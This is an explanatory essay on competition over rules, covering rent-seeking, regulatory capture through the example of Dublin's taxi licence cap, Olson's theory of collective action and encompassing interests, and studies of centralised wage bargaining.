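# Competition over the rules: special-interest coalitions, regulatory capture and the defences against them

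## Playing within rules and changing the rules

Firms, unions, professions and other groups compete under rules, the laws, standards and procedures that bind them, by offering a better product, a lower price or more skilled work. They also compete over the rules by pressing lawmakers, regulators and standards committees to change them. Economists and political scientists have studied the contest over rules closely since the 1960s, under headings such as rent-seeking, regulatory capture and the theory of interest groups. Much of their work starts from the observation that a seller who competes under sound rules has to please buyers to earn more, while a seller who gets the rules changed may earn more and leave buyers worse off.

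A taxi firm can compete within the rules or try to change them. It can buy newer cars and answer the phone faster, which gives passengers better service and forces other firms to match it. Or it can join the other licence holders and ask the city to stop issuing licences. As the city grows, each holder's income then rises without any benefit to passengers. The owner's choice depends largely on which option costs less. The textbook chapter *Rent Seeking* (2003) describes a steel company that is losing money to foreign competitors and could either build a modern factory or pay lobbyists to get imports blocked. The company lobbies if that costs less than the factory.

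### A licence worth four cars

Taxis are a clear example because the trade has no obvious need for a cap on the number of cabs. A working paper from the FTC, the US competition regulator, compares taxi service to wheat farming because both have many small sellers, easy entry, and no sign that large firms do better than small ones.

Ireland capped its taxi numbers in 1978. The economist Sean Barrett, in *Regulatory Capture, Property Rights and Taxi Deregulation*, traces the decision to pressure from licence holders, who had complained that too many cabs were depressing their incomes and who blockaded streets. Dublin had 1,800 taxis that year and still had 1,800 in 1991, although the country had grown richer and the number of foreign visitors had tripled. Holders could sell their licences, and the price of one in Dublin rose from €4,400 in 1980 to €114,000 in 2000. Gorecki (2014), in *Taxi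 Regulation in Ireland*, puts the 2000 price at €42,300 in 1980 money, which is still almost a tenfold rise. In the late 1990s a licence cost more than four times as much as the Toyota that taxi drivers most often bought.

The state also set maximum fares, so the shortage showed up mainly as queues. According to Gorecki, 77% of Dublin passengers waited more than five minutes for a taxi in 1997. Barrett reports that waits of over 90 minutes were common late at night.

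A court case ended the cap on taxi licences. In 1999 the minister responsible proposed giving every Dublin licence holder one more licence and issuing only 500 to anyone else. Four drivers of hackneys, which passengers book by phone and may not hail, challenged the plan, and in 2000 the High Court ruled that it wrongly shut out everyone who did not already hold a licence. The government then lifted the limits. By 2001 the share of Dublin passengers waiting more than five minutes had dropped to 52.5%, and two years after the change Ireland had 11,630 taxis, up from 3,913.

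### Moves and rules

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Brennan and Buchanan use poker to distinguish choosing rules from playing within them. A group deciding between stud and draw poker is choosing rules, while a player deciding whether to fold in a game of stud is playing within them. James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of his career arguing that economists focused too much on how people act within rules and too little on how the rules are chosen.

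The line between playing within the rules and changing them is harder to see in politics, because rules come in layers. Where the law lets landowners burn brush, a landowner who lights a pile is making a move within the rules. A legislature that bans burning changes the landowner's rules, but it is also making a move under its own rule of majority voting. The same applies to anyone who petitions a government. The Dublin licence holders changed the rules of the taxi trade by making a move within Irish politics. A firm can therefore rewrite the terms of its market without breaking any rule, so objections to its conduct have to rest on something other than cheating.

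### Rent, transfer and social loss

Economists call the licence holders' gain a rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. A driver who would stay in the trade for €500 a week and earns €700 receives a rent of €200. The first taxi firm with better cars may also earn a rent until its rivals buy the same cars, and the hope of that temporary income gives firms a good reason to invest in them. Rivals cannot compete away the rent from a licence cap, so it lasts as long as the law does.

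Where holders can sell the privilege, its price gives a rough measure of the rent. A buyer who wants a return of 10% a year and expects the cap to stay will pay about ten years' rent, so a price of €114,000 would fit a rent of some €11,400 a year. That buyer makes only an ordinary return, and the windfall goes to whoever held the licence while it was becoming scarce. In Dublin, many later buyers of taxi licences had mortgaged their houses, and drivers who rented a car and licence handed over about half their fares in 1997. So when the cap was removed, much of the loss fell on people who had never enjoyed the gain. Irish judges refused compensation, holding that a licence carries an implied condition that the law may change, but an official panel recommended hardship payments.

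Rent-seeking is the spending of resources to win or keep a rent rather than to produce something of value. The idea came out of a puzzle about monopoly. When a monopolist raises its price, the extra money paid by those who keep buying is a transfer to the seller, which leaves the total unchanged. The purchases that no longer happen are a social loss, because buyers go without something they valued above its cost and nobody receives the difference. Economists in the 1950s counted only this loss and estimated it at less than a tenth of one per cent of United States national product, surprisingly little for a problem the profession had denounced for decades.

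In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, the economist Gordon Tullock (2003) recalls an argument he made in the 1960s. Suppose a firm can get rid of all its competitors by spending $99, and will then earn a monopoly profit of $100. If it does so, proper accounts will show a profit of only $1. Anyone who measures monopoly by reported profit will find almost none, though $99 worth of effort has gone into securing a privilege. Tullock compared this with theft. Stolen money only changes hands, but the burglar's working hours and the householder's locks use up resources, and they do so only because theft is profitable. Three journals rejected his original paper before a fourth published it in 1967. Anne Krueger, who was studying import licences in India and Turkey and had apparently not seen it, introduced the name "rent-seeking" in 1974.

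### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

Suppose a firm in a town of 1,000 customers asks the council for a privilege worth €10,000 to the firm. The privilege would cost each customer €20 in higher prices and poorer service, or €20,000 in total. Half of that would be a transfer to the firm, and the other half would benefit nobody.

That is more wasteful than a plain monopoly. With constant costs and a straight-line demand curve, buyers lose 15 for every 10 that a monopolist gains. A privilege can be more wasteful partly because of queues. A passenger who waits an hour in the rain loses that hour, while the driver gains only by having no empty time between fares.

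Lobbying adds a further loss, because any lobbyists the firm has to hire to get its way cannot spend that working time on anything else.

| Spent on lobbying | Firm's net gain | Customers' loss | Loss to the town as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 9 | 1 | 20 | 19 |

In every row of the table, the firm gains and the town loses. The table assumes that the spending uses up real work. A bribe to a councillor would instead count as another transfer, so by this narrow measure bribery can waste less than honest lobbying. The measure leaves out a lot, including the harm bribery does to a council.

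The customers stand to lose twice what the firm stands to gain, and they have 1,000 votes, but the firm will probably win. Each customer has only €20 at stake, and finding out what the council proposes and turning up to oppose it takes an evening. Most will sensibly stay at home, and many will never learn why prices went up. The firm has €10,000 at stake and one owner, who needs nobody's agreement to act. Economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, and Mancur Olson used related reasoning in his theory of which groups manage to organise. A hundred such privileges, each for a different trade, would cost every customer €2,000, even though opposing any one of them would not be worth an evening.

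### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

With the same numbers, the vote changes if people decide before anyone knows who will own the favoured firm. Suppose each of 1,000 townspeople has an equal chance of owning it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of €10,000 is worth €10, but the privilege will cost each person €20, so everyone votes against it, even if they care only about their own money. If the town granted a privilege to each person in turn, everyone would collect €10,000 once and pay €20,000 over the thousand rounds.

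Buchanan and Tullock had argued in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), that people agree more easily on rules than on particular decisions, because a rule covers many cases over many years and few people can predict which side they will be on in those cases. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a dairy farmer, who will fight a cut in the support price of milk because it would plainly cost him money. He may still back a general rule against political interference in any price, since he also buys feed, fuel and machinery and cannot easily work out whether he would end up ahead.

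Buchanan and Tullock also asked what it would take for a self-interested person to press for a slanted rule at this early stage. He would have to foresee which issues will arise and how a fair rule would settle them, and know of a different rule that would serve him better on some of them. They grant that this may often be possible. But his gains on those issues must also exceed his losses from the slanted rule on all the others, and judging that takes something close to omniscience. Everyone else must also accept the rule.

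The argument depends heavily on this last condition, but simply assumes that unanimity holds at the founding stage. It puts aside the question of who chooses the rule for choosing rules. By its own account, the analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion in which one group already has the upper hand, because that group's members know quite well where they will stand. *Rules for Non-Radicals*, Econlib's review of the 1985 book, accepts that uncertainty widens the room for agreement, but leaves open whether it does so enough to make unanimity a workable standard.

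Ordinary rule-making has neither safeguard. The Dublin licence holders of 1978 knew which side of the cap they would be on, and the measure covered only one trade. The government did not need anything close to general consent, because it could act by statutory instrument, a regulation that a minister makes under an existing law. Most of the rules that matter to a business come about in roughly this way, one sector at a time, when the parties already know how a rule would affect them.

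### Rules that need changing

Bad rules need changing, and somebody has to do the work. The four hackney drivers who went to court in 2000 wanted to change the rules, as the blockaders had, and presumably had their own incomes in mind. The difference was that their change lowered the cost of entering the trade, which Barrett puts at €125,000 for car and licence together before the ruling and €29,300 after it.

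Effects are open to dispute, however, and a group that wants protection will usually have an argument that others might share. The Australian Taxi Industry Association's *Competition and Regulation Report* (2011) presents the trade's case. It points out that the number of Dublin taxi licences rose by 530% between 1997 and 2008 while demand rose by 6%, and that the number of drivers working more than 70 hours a week more than doubled in the last three of those years. The association has an interest, but long hours are a real harm that passengers' waiting times don't measure. The licence figure is weaker evidence, since many of the newcomers drove part-time. Gorecki credits these part-time drivers with some of the further fall in the average Dublin wait, from 8.3 minutes in 2005 to 6.2 in 2008.

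In 2010, during the recession, the Irish state again stopped issuing new licences, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. A study that the transport department commissioned the following year suggested that there were 13 to 22% too many taxis. Gorecki thinks this estimate is too high, and notes that even if it were right, the surplus would have gone by 2017 at the latest, but the ban had no end date. The state had also banned the sale of licences, so outsiders could no longer see the licence price, the one figure that had shown them how much the earlier cap was worth.

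Someone must hold the power to make and amend rules, and whoever holds it is worth lobbying. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Buchanan described the task as balancing the coercion that citizens need for their protection against the risk that special-interest groups will exploit it. A cap on taxi numbers in one place does limited damage to a growing economy. The problem is more serious when a firm with €10,000 to spare can routinely expect a higher return from a lobbyist than from a better car, and its competitors have noticed. When does the power to change rules undo the benefits of competing under them?

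## Why small groups organise and large groups often do not

Most interests, unlike the firm that lobbied its town council, have many members, who must find each other and agree on who pays. In the 1960s many economists and political scientists assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) argued that they may not, even if they are all rational, agree on the goal and would gain from reaching it.

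### Who pays for the campaign

A tariff on imported wheat raises the price for every wheat farmer in the country, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it. Olson calls such a benefit a collective good because once some members of a group have it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. He assumes that members act in their own interest, that contributing takes money or time, and that each member receives only a share of the group's gain.

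Suppose a campaign costs €10 and brings the group €100. A member who pays the whole bill still gains if their share of the €100 is more than €10. In Olson's notation, F is the member's fraction of the gain, V is the gain to the whole group and C is the cost, and the member will pay if F > C/V. Here C/V is one tenth, so a member who gets more than a tenth of the gain will pay for the whole campaign.

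| Equal members | Gain to each | Result for a member who pays alone | Olson's name for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €20 | €10 better off | Privileged |
| 20 | €5 | €5 worse off | Intermediate |
| 1,000 | €0.10 | €9.90 worse off | Latent |

Any one of the five would rather pay the whole bill than go without. Nobody in the group of 20 would, but three of them could split the cost and still gain. Olson calls a group intermediate if no member would pay alone but members notice whether a particular member contributes, as 20 firms in one trade probably would. They can then bargain, and he thought such a group might or might not organise. In the group of 1,000, one person's refusal makes no visible difference, so nobody has a reason to react to it. Each member does best by leaving the cost to others, which economists call free riding.

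Olson argues that one member's refusal to pay dues would not drive others out of a large organisation, because it barely changes what anyone else has to pay. A sensible member therefore has little reason to pay out of fear that others would also refuse and the campaign would collapse.

Even a privileged group can fail. Each of the five members would rather pay and gain €10 than see the campaign collapse, but would prefer to gain €20 by letting somebody else pay. If all five must decide at once without talking, and all are equally likely to pay, then paying and waiting are worth the same to each member when that likelihood is about 16%. There is then a 42% chance that nobody pays. Olson recognised that such a standoff was possible but doubted that members would keep making the same mistake for ever.

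### The largest member carries the cost

Groups that do act usually stop too early. Suppose a campaign has four stages that cost €10 each and add €100, €60, €30 and €12 to the group's income. The group as a whole should pay for all four, because each adds more than it costs. A member who receives a fifth of the gain gets €20 from the first stage and €12 from the second, but only €6 from the third, so they have no reason to pay for more than two.

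Now suppose that one large firm gets half of any gain and five small firms get a tenth each. The large firm will pay for three stages, since its half of the third is worth €15. No small firm gets more than €10 from any stage, so none of them pays. The large firm spends €30 and collects €95, while each small firm collects €19 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, in quotation marks because he did not mean it as a moral charge. He thought it helped explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. An unequal group also pays for more stages than an equal one, so an industry with a single dominant firm may lobby effectively even if it contains hundreds of small ones.

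### Why some large groups organise anyway

Olson argued that large unions, farm lobbies and medical associations manage to organise by using selective incentives, which reward or penalise members individually according to whether they contribute. States similarly make taxes compulsory, because even patriotic citizens do not fund an army by donation.

Olson drew some of his best evidence from American unions. A 1947 law required a union to win a secret ballot before it could make membership compulsory, and unions won 97% of these ballots over the first four years. Yet in many local branches fewer than 5% of members came to meetings. Olson thought these facts were consistent, since a worker gains from a strong union but not from personally attending its meetings. He also doubted that large national unions could last without some compulsion, but the ballots cannot establish that.

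Other organisations attract members with services. American doctors who belonged to their medical society could count on its help if a patient sued them. According to Olson's dictionary entry *Collective Action* (2008), farm organisations in the United States and elsewhere deduct much of their dues from the rebates that farmers receive from associated cooperatives and insurance companies. Lobbying is then a by-product of an organisation that people join for other reasons. This may explain why some lobbies take positions that many of their members dislike, since a doctor who needs legal protection will not resign over a policy statement.

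Established groups have more of these tools than outsiders do. The unemployed have no workplace where they can gather, and people who would like to enter a closed trade have no association that could withhold anything from them. The Dublin hackney drivers' court case was therefore unusual, because the ruling benefited thousands of would-be taxi drivers who had not brought it. Four people were apparently willing to act for all of them, as members of a privileged group would.

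### Villages that police themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had shared a pasture, forest or irrigation system and looked after it for generations without a government or a private owner in charge. One case in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids families to send more cows to the common alpine pasture than they can feed over the winter. A local official fines anyone who breaks the rule.

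A fine is a selective incentive, so Olson could accept the case without changing his theory. Ostrom's evidence counts against a conclusion many people drew from his work, that someone outside the group has to compel its members to cooperate. The question of who will monitor them remains, since enforcement is itself a collective good. In Törbel the official had an incentive to enforce the rules because he kept half of each fine.

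Small groups can also struggle to organise. In *Group Size and Collective Action* (2001), Agrawal and Goyal studied 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that monitor and protect their community forests, and found that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. A likely reason is that a guard costs about the same everywhere, so small villages have trouble raising the wage, while large ones have trouble making everybody pay.

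These communities have advantages that most political interests lack. Villagers meet daily and can see whose cows are on the pasture. A country's sugar buyers do not know each other and cannot fine one another for ignoring a vote on import quotas.

### When numbers help

Olson's arithmetic depends on whether the total gain grows with the group. The table above holds it at €100 however many people share it. If a law would instead give every member €20, a group of 1,000 would gain €20,000, and any one member would still come out ahead by paying the €10. Olson noted this case in a footnote but dismissed it as empirically trivial, because he expected large groups to want things that cost far more than one member could recover. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) treat it as the key issue in the dispute. Economists say a benefit has jointness of supply when extra members can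 enjoy it with little or no loss to the others. Tariffs have this property to a large degree, since a 10% tariff protects each producer equally whether there are ten of them or a thousand.

Cost matters as well. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled several groups that compete for a prize only one can win, where a group's chance of winning equals its share of everybody's total effort. Each member chooses how much effort to give. With linear costs the tenth hour of effort is no harder to give than the first. With quadratic or cubic costs each further hour is harder than the last. For a group of 40 against a group of 10, their equations give the larger group these chances of winning:

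| Cost of effort | Members divide the prize | Each member enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20% | 50% |
| Quadratic | 50% | 67% |
| Cubic | 61% | 72% |

Olson's result holds in the top left corner, where the small group wins four times out of five. As costs steepen, the advantage moves to the larger group, because 40 people can spread the effort more thinly than ten and so avoid the most expensive contributions. Members of the larger group still gain less each, even when their group wins more often. If the winning group divides a prize of €100 and costs are cubic, each of the 40 can expect a net gain of about €1.50, and each of the ten about €3.80.

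Esteban and Ray expect the cost of lobbying to rise steeply where people give their time, since a day has only 24 hours, and where poor people give money they can hardly spare. Wealthy groups often pay others to do the work, so their costs rise more slowly and their lobbies tend to stay narrow. Esteban and Ray's examples are tax cuts and tariffs, which are also the issues for which people most often cite Olson.

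The model also assumes that the first bit of effort is almost no burden, so everybody contributes something. In the town of 1,000 customers, each had to give up an evening before their opposition to the privilege could have any effect. When a minimum effort like that is required, most members of a large group may give nothing, however the burden changes with further effort.

### People who act from conviction

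Many people give time and money to causes that bring them no personal gain. Olson claimed that his argument would hold even for unselfish people, if they were rational. He compared someone whose contribution makes no noticeable difference to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail, who looks more like a crank than a saint.

This reply is weak because, in the group of 1,000, a €10 contribution still produces €100 of benefit, even if nobody notices their ten cents. A member who cared about the others as much as about themselves would pay. Olson is more convincing when he treats guilt and pride as selective incentives, because only those who fail to contribute feel guilty. But he declined to use moral motives to explain any actual lobby, partly because nobody can prove a person's motives and he feared that relying on them would make his theory untestable.

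Experiments suggest that Mancur Olson's theory left out something important. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, a laboratory study, found that groups of up to 100 people could provide a collective good much as small groups did, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference. But the participants did not have to find each other or build an organisation first, and 100 is far fewer than the customers of a national industry.

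Weak and scattered interests often prevail in politics too, Gunnar Trumbull of Harvard Business School argues in *Strength in Numbers*. According to the summary in Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), the public trusts such groups more because they look less self-interested, and consumers can ally with exporters against trade barriers. Officials sometimes act for people who have not organised. Franklin Roosevelt's government, for example, started a federal pension before retired Americans thought of themselves as a political group. The article adds that the internet has made it far easier for people to find each other. AI agents may make it easier still. Easier contact removes one of the obstacles Olson identified, but members of an online campaign can still leave the work to others.

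### Rival groups

Olson mostly asked whether a single group would organise. Gary Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, asked what happens when the people who pay for a privilege resist it. His answer depends on the privilege's deadweight cost, the loss it causes to society as a whole. Suppose that a price support gives farmers €50 for every €100 it costs everyone else, while a cash grant gives them €90. Giving farmers €90 would then cost others €180 through the price support and €100 through the grant, so taxpayers and consumers have more reason to fight the price support. Farmers also have less reason to lobby for it, because each euro it costs others brings them less. Becker concluded that competition between groups tends to favour efficient policies, and that it can lead governments both to correct market failures and to reward the powerful.

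Olson's free-rider problem also arises in Becker's model. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (2008), a paper on farm policy, notes that the pressure a group can exert in that model depends partly on how well it controls free riding. In the town of 1,000 customers, removing the waste would have cut each person's loss from €20 to €10, and neither loss is worth spending an evening to oppose. Doubling the loss therefore produces no extra resistance unless the losers have already organised or one of them has a great deal at stake.

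There is little evidence that opposing groups respond to each other's pressure. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Amy Ando studied the pressure that groups put on the US government over additions to its list of endangered species. Groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but her results did not support the idea that pressure from one side changes pressure from the other. The study covers only one kind of decision, and Becker's account may fit much better where two well-funded industries want opposite rules.

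Olson's theory therefore holds up better as a claim about stakes and costs than as one about group size. Five firms that each stand to gain millions from a change in a safety rule can share the cost of a lobbyist, or one of them can pay for it alone. Their customers may be numerous enough to win if the issue makes the news and people care about it, but most rule changes get no such attention. Whether the firms then do much harm depends on how much of the cost of the rule change they bear themselves.

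## Narrow and encompassing interests

A group that wins a privilege bears part of the damage the privilege does to the economy, because its members depend on that economy too. Olson argued that the group's share of the damage depends on its share of society's income. Suppose the group earns a fraction F of that income. If a policy lets it take G from other people and shrinks total income by L, the group bears about F × L of that loss. It gains whenever G > F × L, so it has reason to accept any loss to society smaller than G/F.

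A trade whose members earn 1% of national income, and so bear about 1% of society's losses, gains from a rule that brings it €1 million as long as the rule costs society less than €100 million. A group that earns one third of national income gains from the same €1 million only if the rule costs society less than €3 million. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, called this the reciprocal rule. He put a typical American lobby's share of the country's earning capacity at less than 1%. Such a lobby has a narrow interest, while the group with a third of national income has an encompassing one. No particular share marks the boundary between the two.

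L is the fall in total income, excluding transfers. The privilege in the town of 1,000 customers brought the firm €10,000 and reduced the town's total income by €10,000. An owner who earned 1% of the town's income would bear €100 of that loss. An owner who earned a third of it would bear €3,333 and would still want the privilege, so owners with an encompassing interest would reject only the most wasteful policies.

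The rule also covers spending that benefits everybody. A group that pays for a road itself, and earns a third of national income, will keep building until the last euro adds €3 to that income. A group that earns 1% will stop when the last euro adds €100. Olson noted that his earlier theory of groups uses the same logic.

### The bandit who settles down

In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Although Feng robbed the people in his territory every year, most of them apparently preferred him to the bandits, and Olson wanted to know why.

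A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect this produce little, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who can hold a territory and keep other gangs out does better by taking a regular share of each harvest, since farmers who keep the rest will plant again. He also gains from preventing murder and from any public work that adds more to his share than it costs him. Olson called him a stationary bandit and compared him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle.

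Olson thought that most governments of large populations began when the leader of an armed band imposed order, rather than by agreement, because free riding defeats voluntary efforts to establish order among so many people. The leader has a reason to do the work, since he can collect a large share of the benefit as tax.

Solitary Way's *Mancur Olson* (2006), a blog post on the theory, compares this ruler with a Mafia family. The family has some reason not to ruin the neighbourhood it preys on, but the government taxes the same people. The ruler has no such competitor, so he has a larger stake in what his subjects produce.

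A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth €100 and pays €5 a year in tax. Interest aside, a ruler who expects to reign for 40 years will collect €200 and leave the mill alone, while one who expects to fall within five years does better by seizing it. A ruler who doesn't care about the future goes back to behaving like a roving bandit. He can promise not to confiscate anything, but his subjects know that no judge can enforce the promise, so they invest less. Olson suggested that subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". He also thought this helped to explain hereditary monarchy. Kings' sons are seldom the ablest candidates, but a king who cares about his heir looks further ahead, and an agreed successor makes a struggle for the throne less likely.

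### How much a ruler takes

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire first published a formal version in 1996. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998) compares the settled bandit with a majority that governs purely for its own benefit. Its main result can be derived with simple algebra. Suppose a country's income is 100 without taxes and falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax, so that at tax rate t it is 100(1 − t). Whoever rules keeps the revenue.

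An autocrat with no other income collects 100t(1 − t), which is largest at a tax rate of 50%. A ruling majority also earns a fraction m of market income, so it receives the revenue plus its own earnings after tax:

100(1 − t) × [t + m(1 − t)]

This is largest when t = (1 − 2m)/(2 − 2m), or when t = 0 if the formula gives a negative number. A majority of poorer voters who together earn a quarter of market income would choose a rate of 33%, and a majority that earns half or more would choose zero.

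| Ruler's share of market income | Tax rate | Total income | Ruler receives | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (autocrat) | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 25% | 33% | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 40% | 17% | 83 | 42 | 42 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A 50% tax rate maximizes the autocrat's revenue, so a slightly lower rate would cost him almost nothing. A majority taxing at 50% would gain from the same cut, because its members' pay and profits would rise while revenue stayed about the same. The majority therefore chooses a lower rate than the autocrat.

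In this example, any ruler who taxes at all ends up with exactly half of the income that remains, because at that share a further point of tax would cost the ruler as much in lost income as it took from other people. A group that earns half of market income would therefore gain nothing by taxing. A clique that controlled the state and earned 1% of market income would choose a tax rate of 49.5%, almost the same as the autocrat's.

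The threshold of one half depends on how strongly tax is assumed to reduce income. If the first point of tax cut total income by only half a point, a ruling group would have to earn two thirds of market income before it chose to take nothing.

McGuire and Olson called a majority above the threshold super-encompassing, and found that it would also provide the ideal amount of public goods. If a dam adds €1.50 to national income for each euro it costs, an autocrat who takes half of all income would get back 75 cents for each euro spent and would not build it. A super-encompassing majority would build it, because taxes spread the cost over everybody and the majority pays the same fraction of the cost as it receives of the gain.

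The model leaves out much of politics. A later version, McGuire's *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015), explicitly assumes that the government acts as a single person, stays in power indefinitely at no cost and knows how its subjects will respond to a tax. It also assumes that everyone pays the same flat rate and that the ruling group has no disputes over how to share the proceeds. The model does not include time, so it cannot cover a ruler who seizes a mill because he expects to lose power. McGuire also found that a greedier ruler may sometimes invest more in public works, to make up for the income that heavy taxes have destroyed.

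Rulers may also want things other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's bandit behaves like a profit-maximising firm, and that Stalin and Mao do not fit the description. Olson had partly answered this, writing that most of the harm from autocracy comes from rulers' desire for armies, prestige and territory. A ruler who wants tanks still needs a productive country to tax, but one who cares more about obedience or doctrine may knowingly ruin his tax base, and Olson's calculation does not apply to him.

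Olson's historical evidence is suggestive. He named the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain as rulers who collected all they could, and he cited research by DeLong and Shleifer showing that European cities grew much faster under less autocratic governments. That pattern fits his account, but it would also appear if already rich trading cities had been better able to win their freedom.

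### Unions as a test

Trade unions allow a closer test because they differ widely in breadth. Some bargain with a single firm, some with an industry, and some with employers across a whole country. Sweden interested Olson because its unions and employers' associations were strong, and strong interest groups should have done it considerable harm. In *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, Olson gave their breadth as one reason they had not done more. A confederation of most manual workers gains little from a tariff that protects one factory, because its other members pay the higher prices.

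In 1988 the economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill extended the idea to all three levels of bargaining. They argued that very central and very local bargaining would both hold wages down and keep employment high, and that industry-level bargaining might do worst. A graph of wages against centralisation would then have a hump in the middle. In *The role of collective bargaining systems for labour market performance*, Denk, Garnero and colleagues quote Calmfors and Driffill's explanation that groups at the middle level are "strong enough to cause major disruptions, but not sufficiently encompassing" to bear much of the cost.

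*Centralisation of Wage Bargaining and Macroeconomic Performance* (Calmfors, 1993) explains the mechanism through prices. If wages make up half the cost of a loaf and one bakery raises pay by 10%, its costs rise by 5%. It cannot charge more than the bakery across the road, so it cuts jobs, which gives the bakers' union a reason to limit its wage demands.

If every bakery in the country raises pay by 10% at the same time, they can all charge 5% more and still sell most of their bread. Their workers pay the higher price only as shoppers. If they spend 2% of their income on bread, it costs them 0.1% of their income, far less than they gain from the raise.

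If all workers in a country without foreign trade get the same raise, no industry can raise its price relative to the others, so no group of workers can pass the cost on to another. Unions then face the same job losses as the union at the single bakery, and have the same reason to limit their wage demands.

Calmfors lists seven ways a wage rise in one part of the economy can harm the rest, including higher prices. Taxpayers support the bakers who lose their jobs, for example, and each extra unemployed person makes it harder for others to find work. National bargainers have to consider all seven. Calmfors therefore expected complete centralisation to restrain wages considerably more than bargaining by separate firms would, so the centralised end of the hump should be lower.

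Foreign trade weakens both the case against industry bargaining and the case for national bargaining. If customers can buy identical steel from abroad, domestic steelmakers cannot raise their prices even when they all act together, so industry bargaining is no longer especially harmful. National bargaining becomes less restrained, because a raise for everybody at home does not make imported goods more expensive. Calmfors expected the hump to persist mainly in industries with little foreign competition.

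### What later studies found

Real countries fit the three levels badly. Calmfors pointed out that the Nordic countries, the usual examples of central bargaining, never settled all wages in one deal. A few large organisations bargained, and manual and office workers had separate unions. In Japan, unions bargained firm by firm, but employers consulted one another informally. Researchers therefore disagreed about where to put each country. Kenworthy (2001) counted more than a dozen attempts to score countries on centralisation or co-ordination, and found that few people had examined the scores carefully.

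Results also changed with the period and the sample. *Calmfors and Driffill Revisited* (Pastore and Shorman, 2018) reports that one early test confirmed the hump for the 1980s but not for the 1970s. The political economist David Soskice thought that Japan and Switzerland had created a false hump, and that the true relationship was a straight line, with better results as co-ordination increased.

Pastore and Shorman found a hump in data for 1993 to 2014. Their middle group was Germany, France, Spain and Italy, between the English-speaking countries and the Nordic countries. They relied mainly on measures that vary from year to year, such as union membership and the share of workers covered by agreements, which differ from the level at which bargaining takes place. With so few countries in the middle, the hump could also reflect other causes of high unemployment in Spain or Italy.

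Most of the evidence does not support the hump. Denk and colleagues, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, list five reviews and studies from 1997 to 2015 that found little support for it. In their own comparison, countries whose unions and employers co-ordinate wages across industries have higher employment and lower unemployment than countries where each firm bargains alone. Countries with industry bargaining but no co-ordination fall between the two, whereas they would do worst if the hump were right. These are associations between countries that differ in many other ways. They still matter for policy because the OECD relied on the hump in 1994 when it advised governments to move bargaining to the level of the firm.

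The evidence supports Olson's idea better than it supports the hump. Driffill (2006), in *The Centralization of Wage Bargaining Revisited*, judges that the half of the prediction that depends on broad interests "has survived scrutiny". This is the claim that highly centralised or co-ordinated bargaining leads to wage restraint and low unemployment. Driffill was judging his own work, but the OECD results point the same way.

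The studies changed the view that bargainers must belong to one organisation before they will consider everyone else. In several countries the metal and engineering industry settles first and the others follow. Its union knows that a large raise would spread, push up the prices its own members pay and perhaps leave them worse off. In the strictest systems the first settlement, or an agreed norm, sets the maximum for every industry. An industry union whose settlement guides the whole country therefore has a much larger stake in the result than its membership alone would give it.

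Industry agreements also began to leave some matters to individual companies. The sociologist Franz Traxler described two waves of this change, the first covering working time from the mid-1980s and the second covering wages from the early 1990s. By then many countries no longer had industry bargaining of the kind Calmfors and Driffill had in mind, and growing trade had exposed more industries to foreign prices. Flexibility also seems to have had benefits. Denk and colleagues found that centralised systems covering many workers tend to have slower productivity growth, while systems in which decentralised bargainers co-ordinate do not.

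### Doubts about broad groups

An organisation may be broad while its leaders answer to a small part of the membership. Suppose that the members of a union federation earn 40% of national income, but skilled workers who earn 4% control its leadership. The members as a whole gain only from policies that cost society less than €2.50 for each euro they take, while the skilled workers can gain from policies that cost society up to €25 for each euro they take.

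In economists' version of this worry, employed "insiders" push up wages at the expense of people without jobs. Calmfors noted that centralisation may not solve this, since the same insiders would probably decide policy in a national union. Denk and colleagues reply that the insider theory has little empirical support, and that unions often care about employment as well as pay. Leaders also need dues and votes from other members, but this restrains them only if ordinary members can remove them or leave, so a large organisation's internal rules matter as much as its size.

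A group can have a high F, its share of national income, and still have too few votes to govern. Property owners who earned half of national income would have no reason to tax everyone for their own benefit, but they might cast only a tenth of the votes. If power passed from them to a majority that earned a quarter of income, the tax rate in the worked example would rise from zero to 33%. Olson argued that this majority would still take less than an autocrat, because its members also earn their living in the market. This argument does not apply to a small party that holds the balance of power in a coalition government. Olson regarded such parties as narrow interests with little reason to consider the losses their demands impose on other people.

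If the property owners did rule, their broad stake would protect total income but not the people who earn little of it. They would adopt a policy that brought them €10 million and cost everyone else €9 million, which would raise national income by €1 million. Olson's condition allows this because it tests for waste, not fairness.

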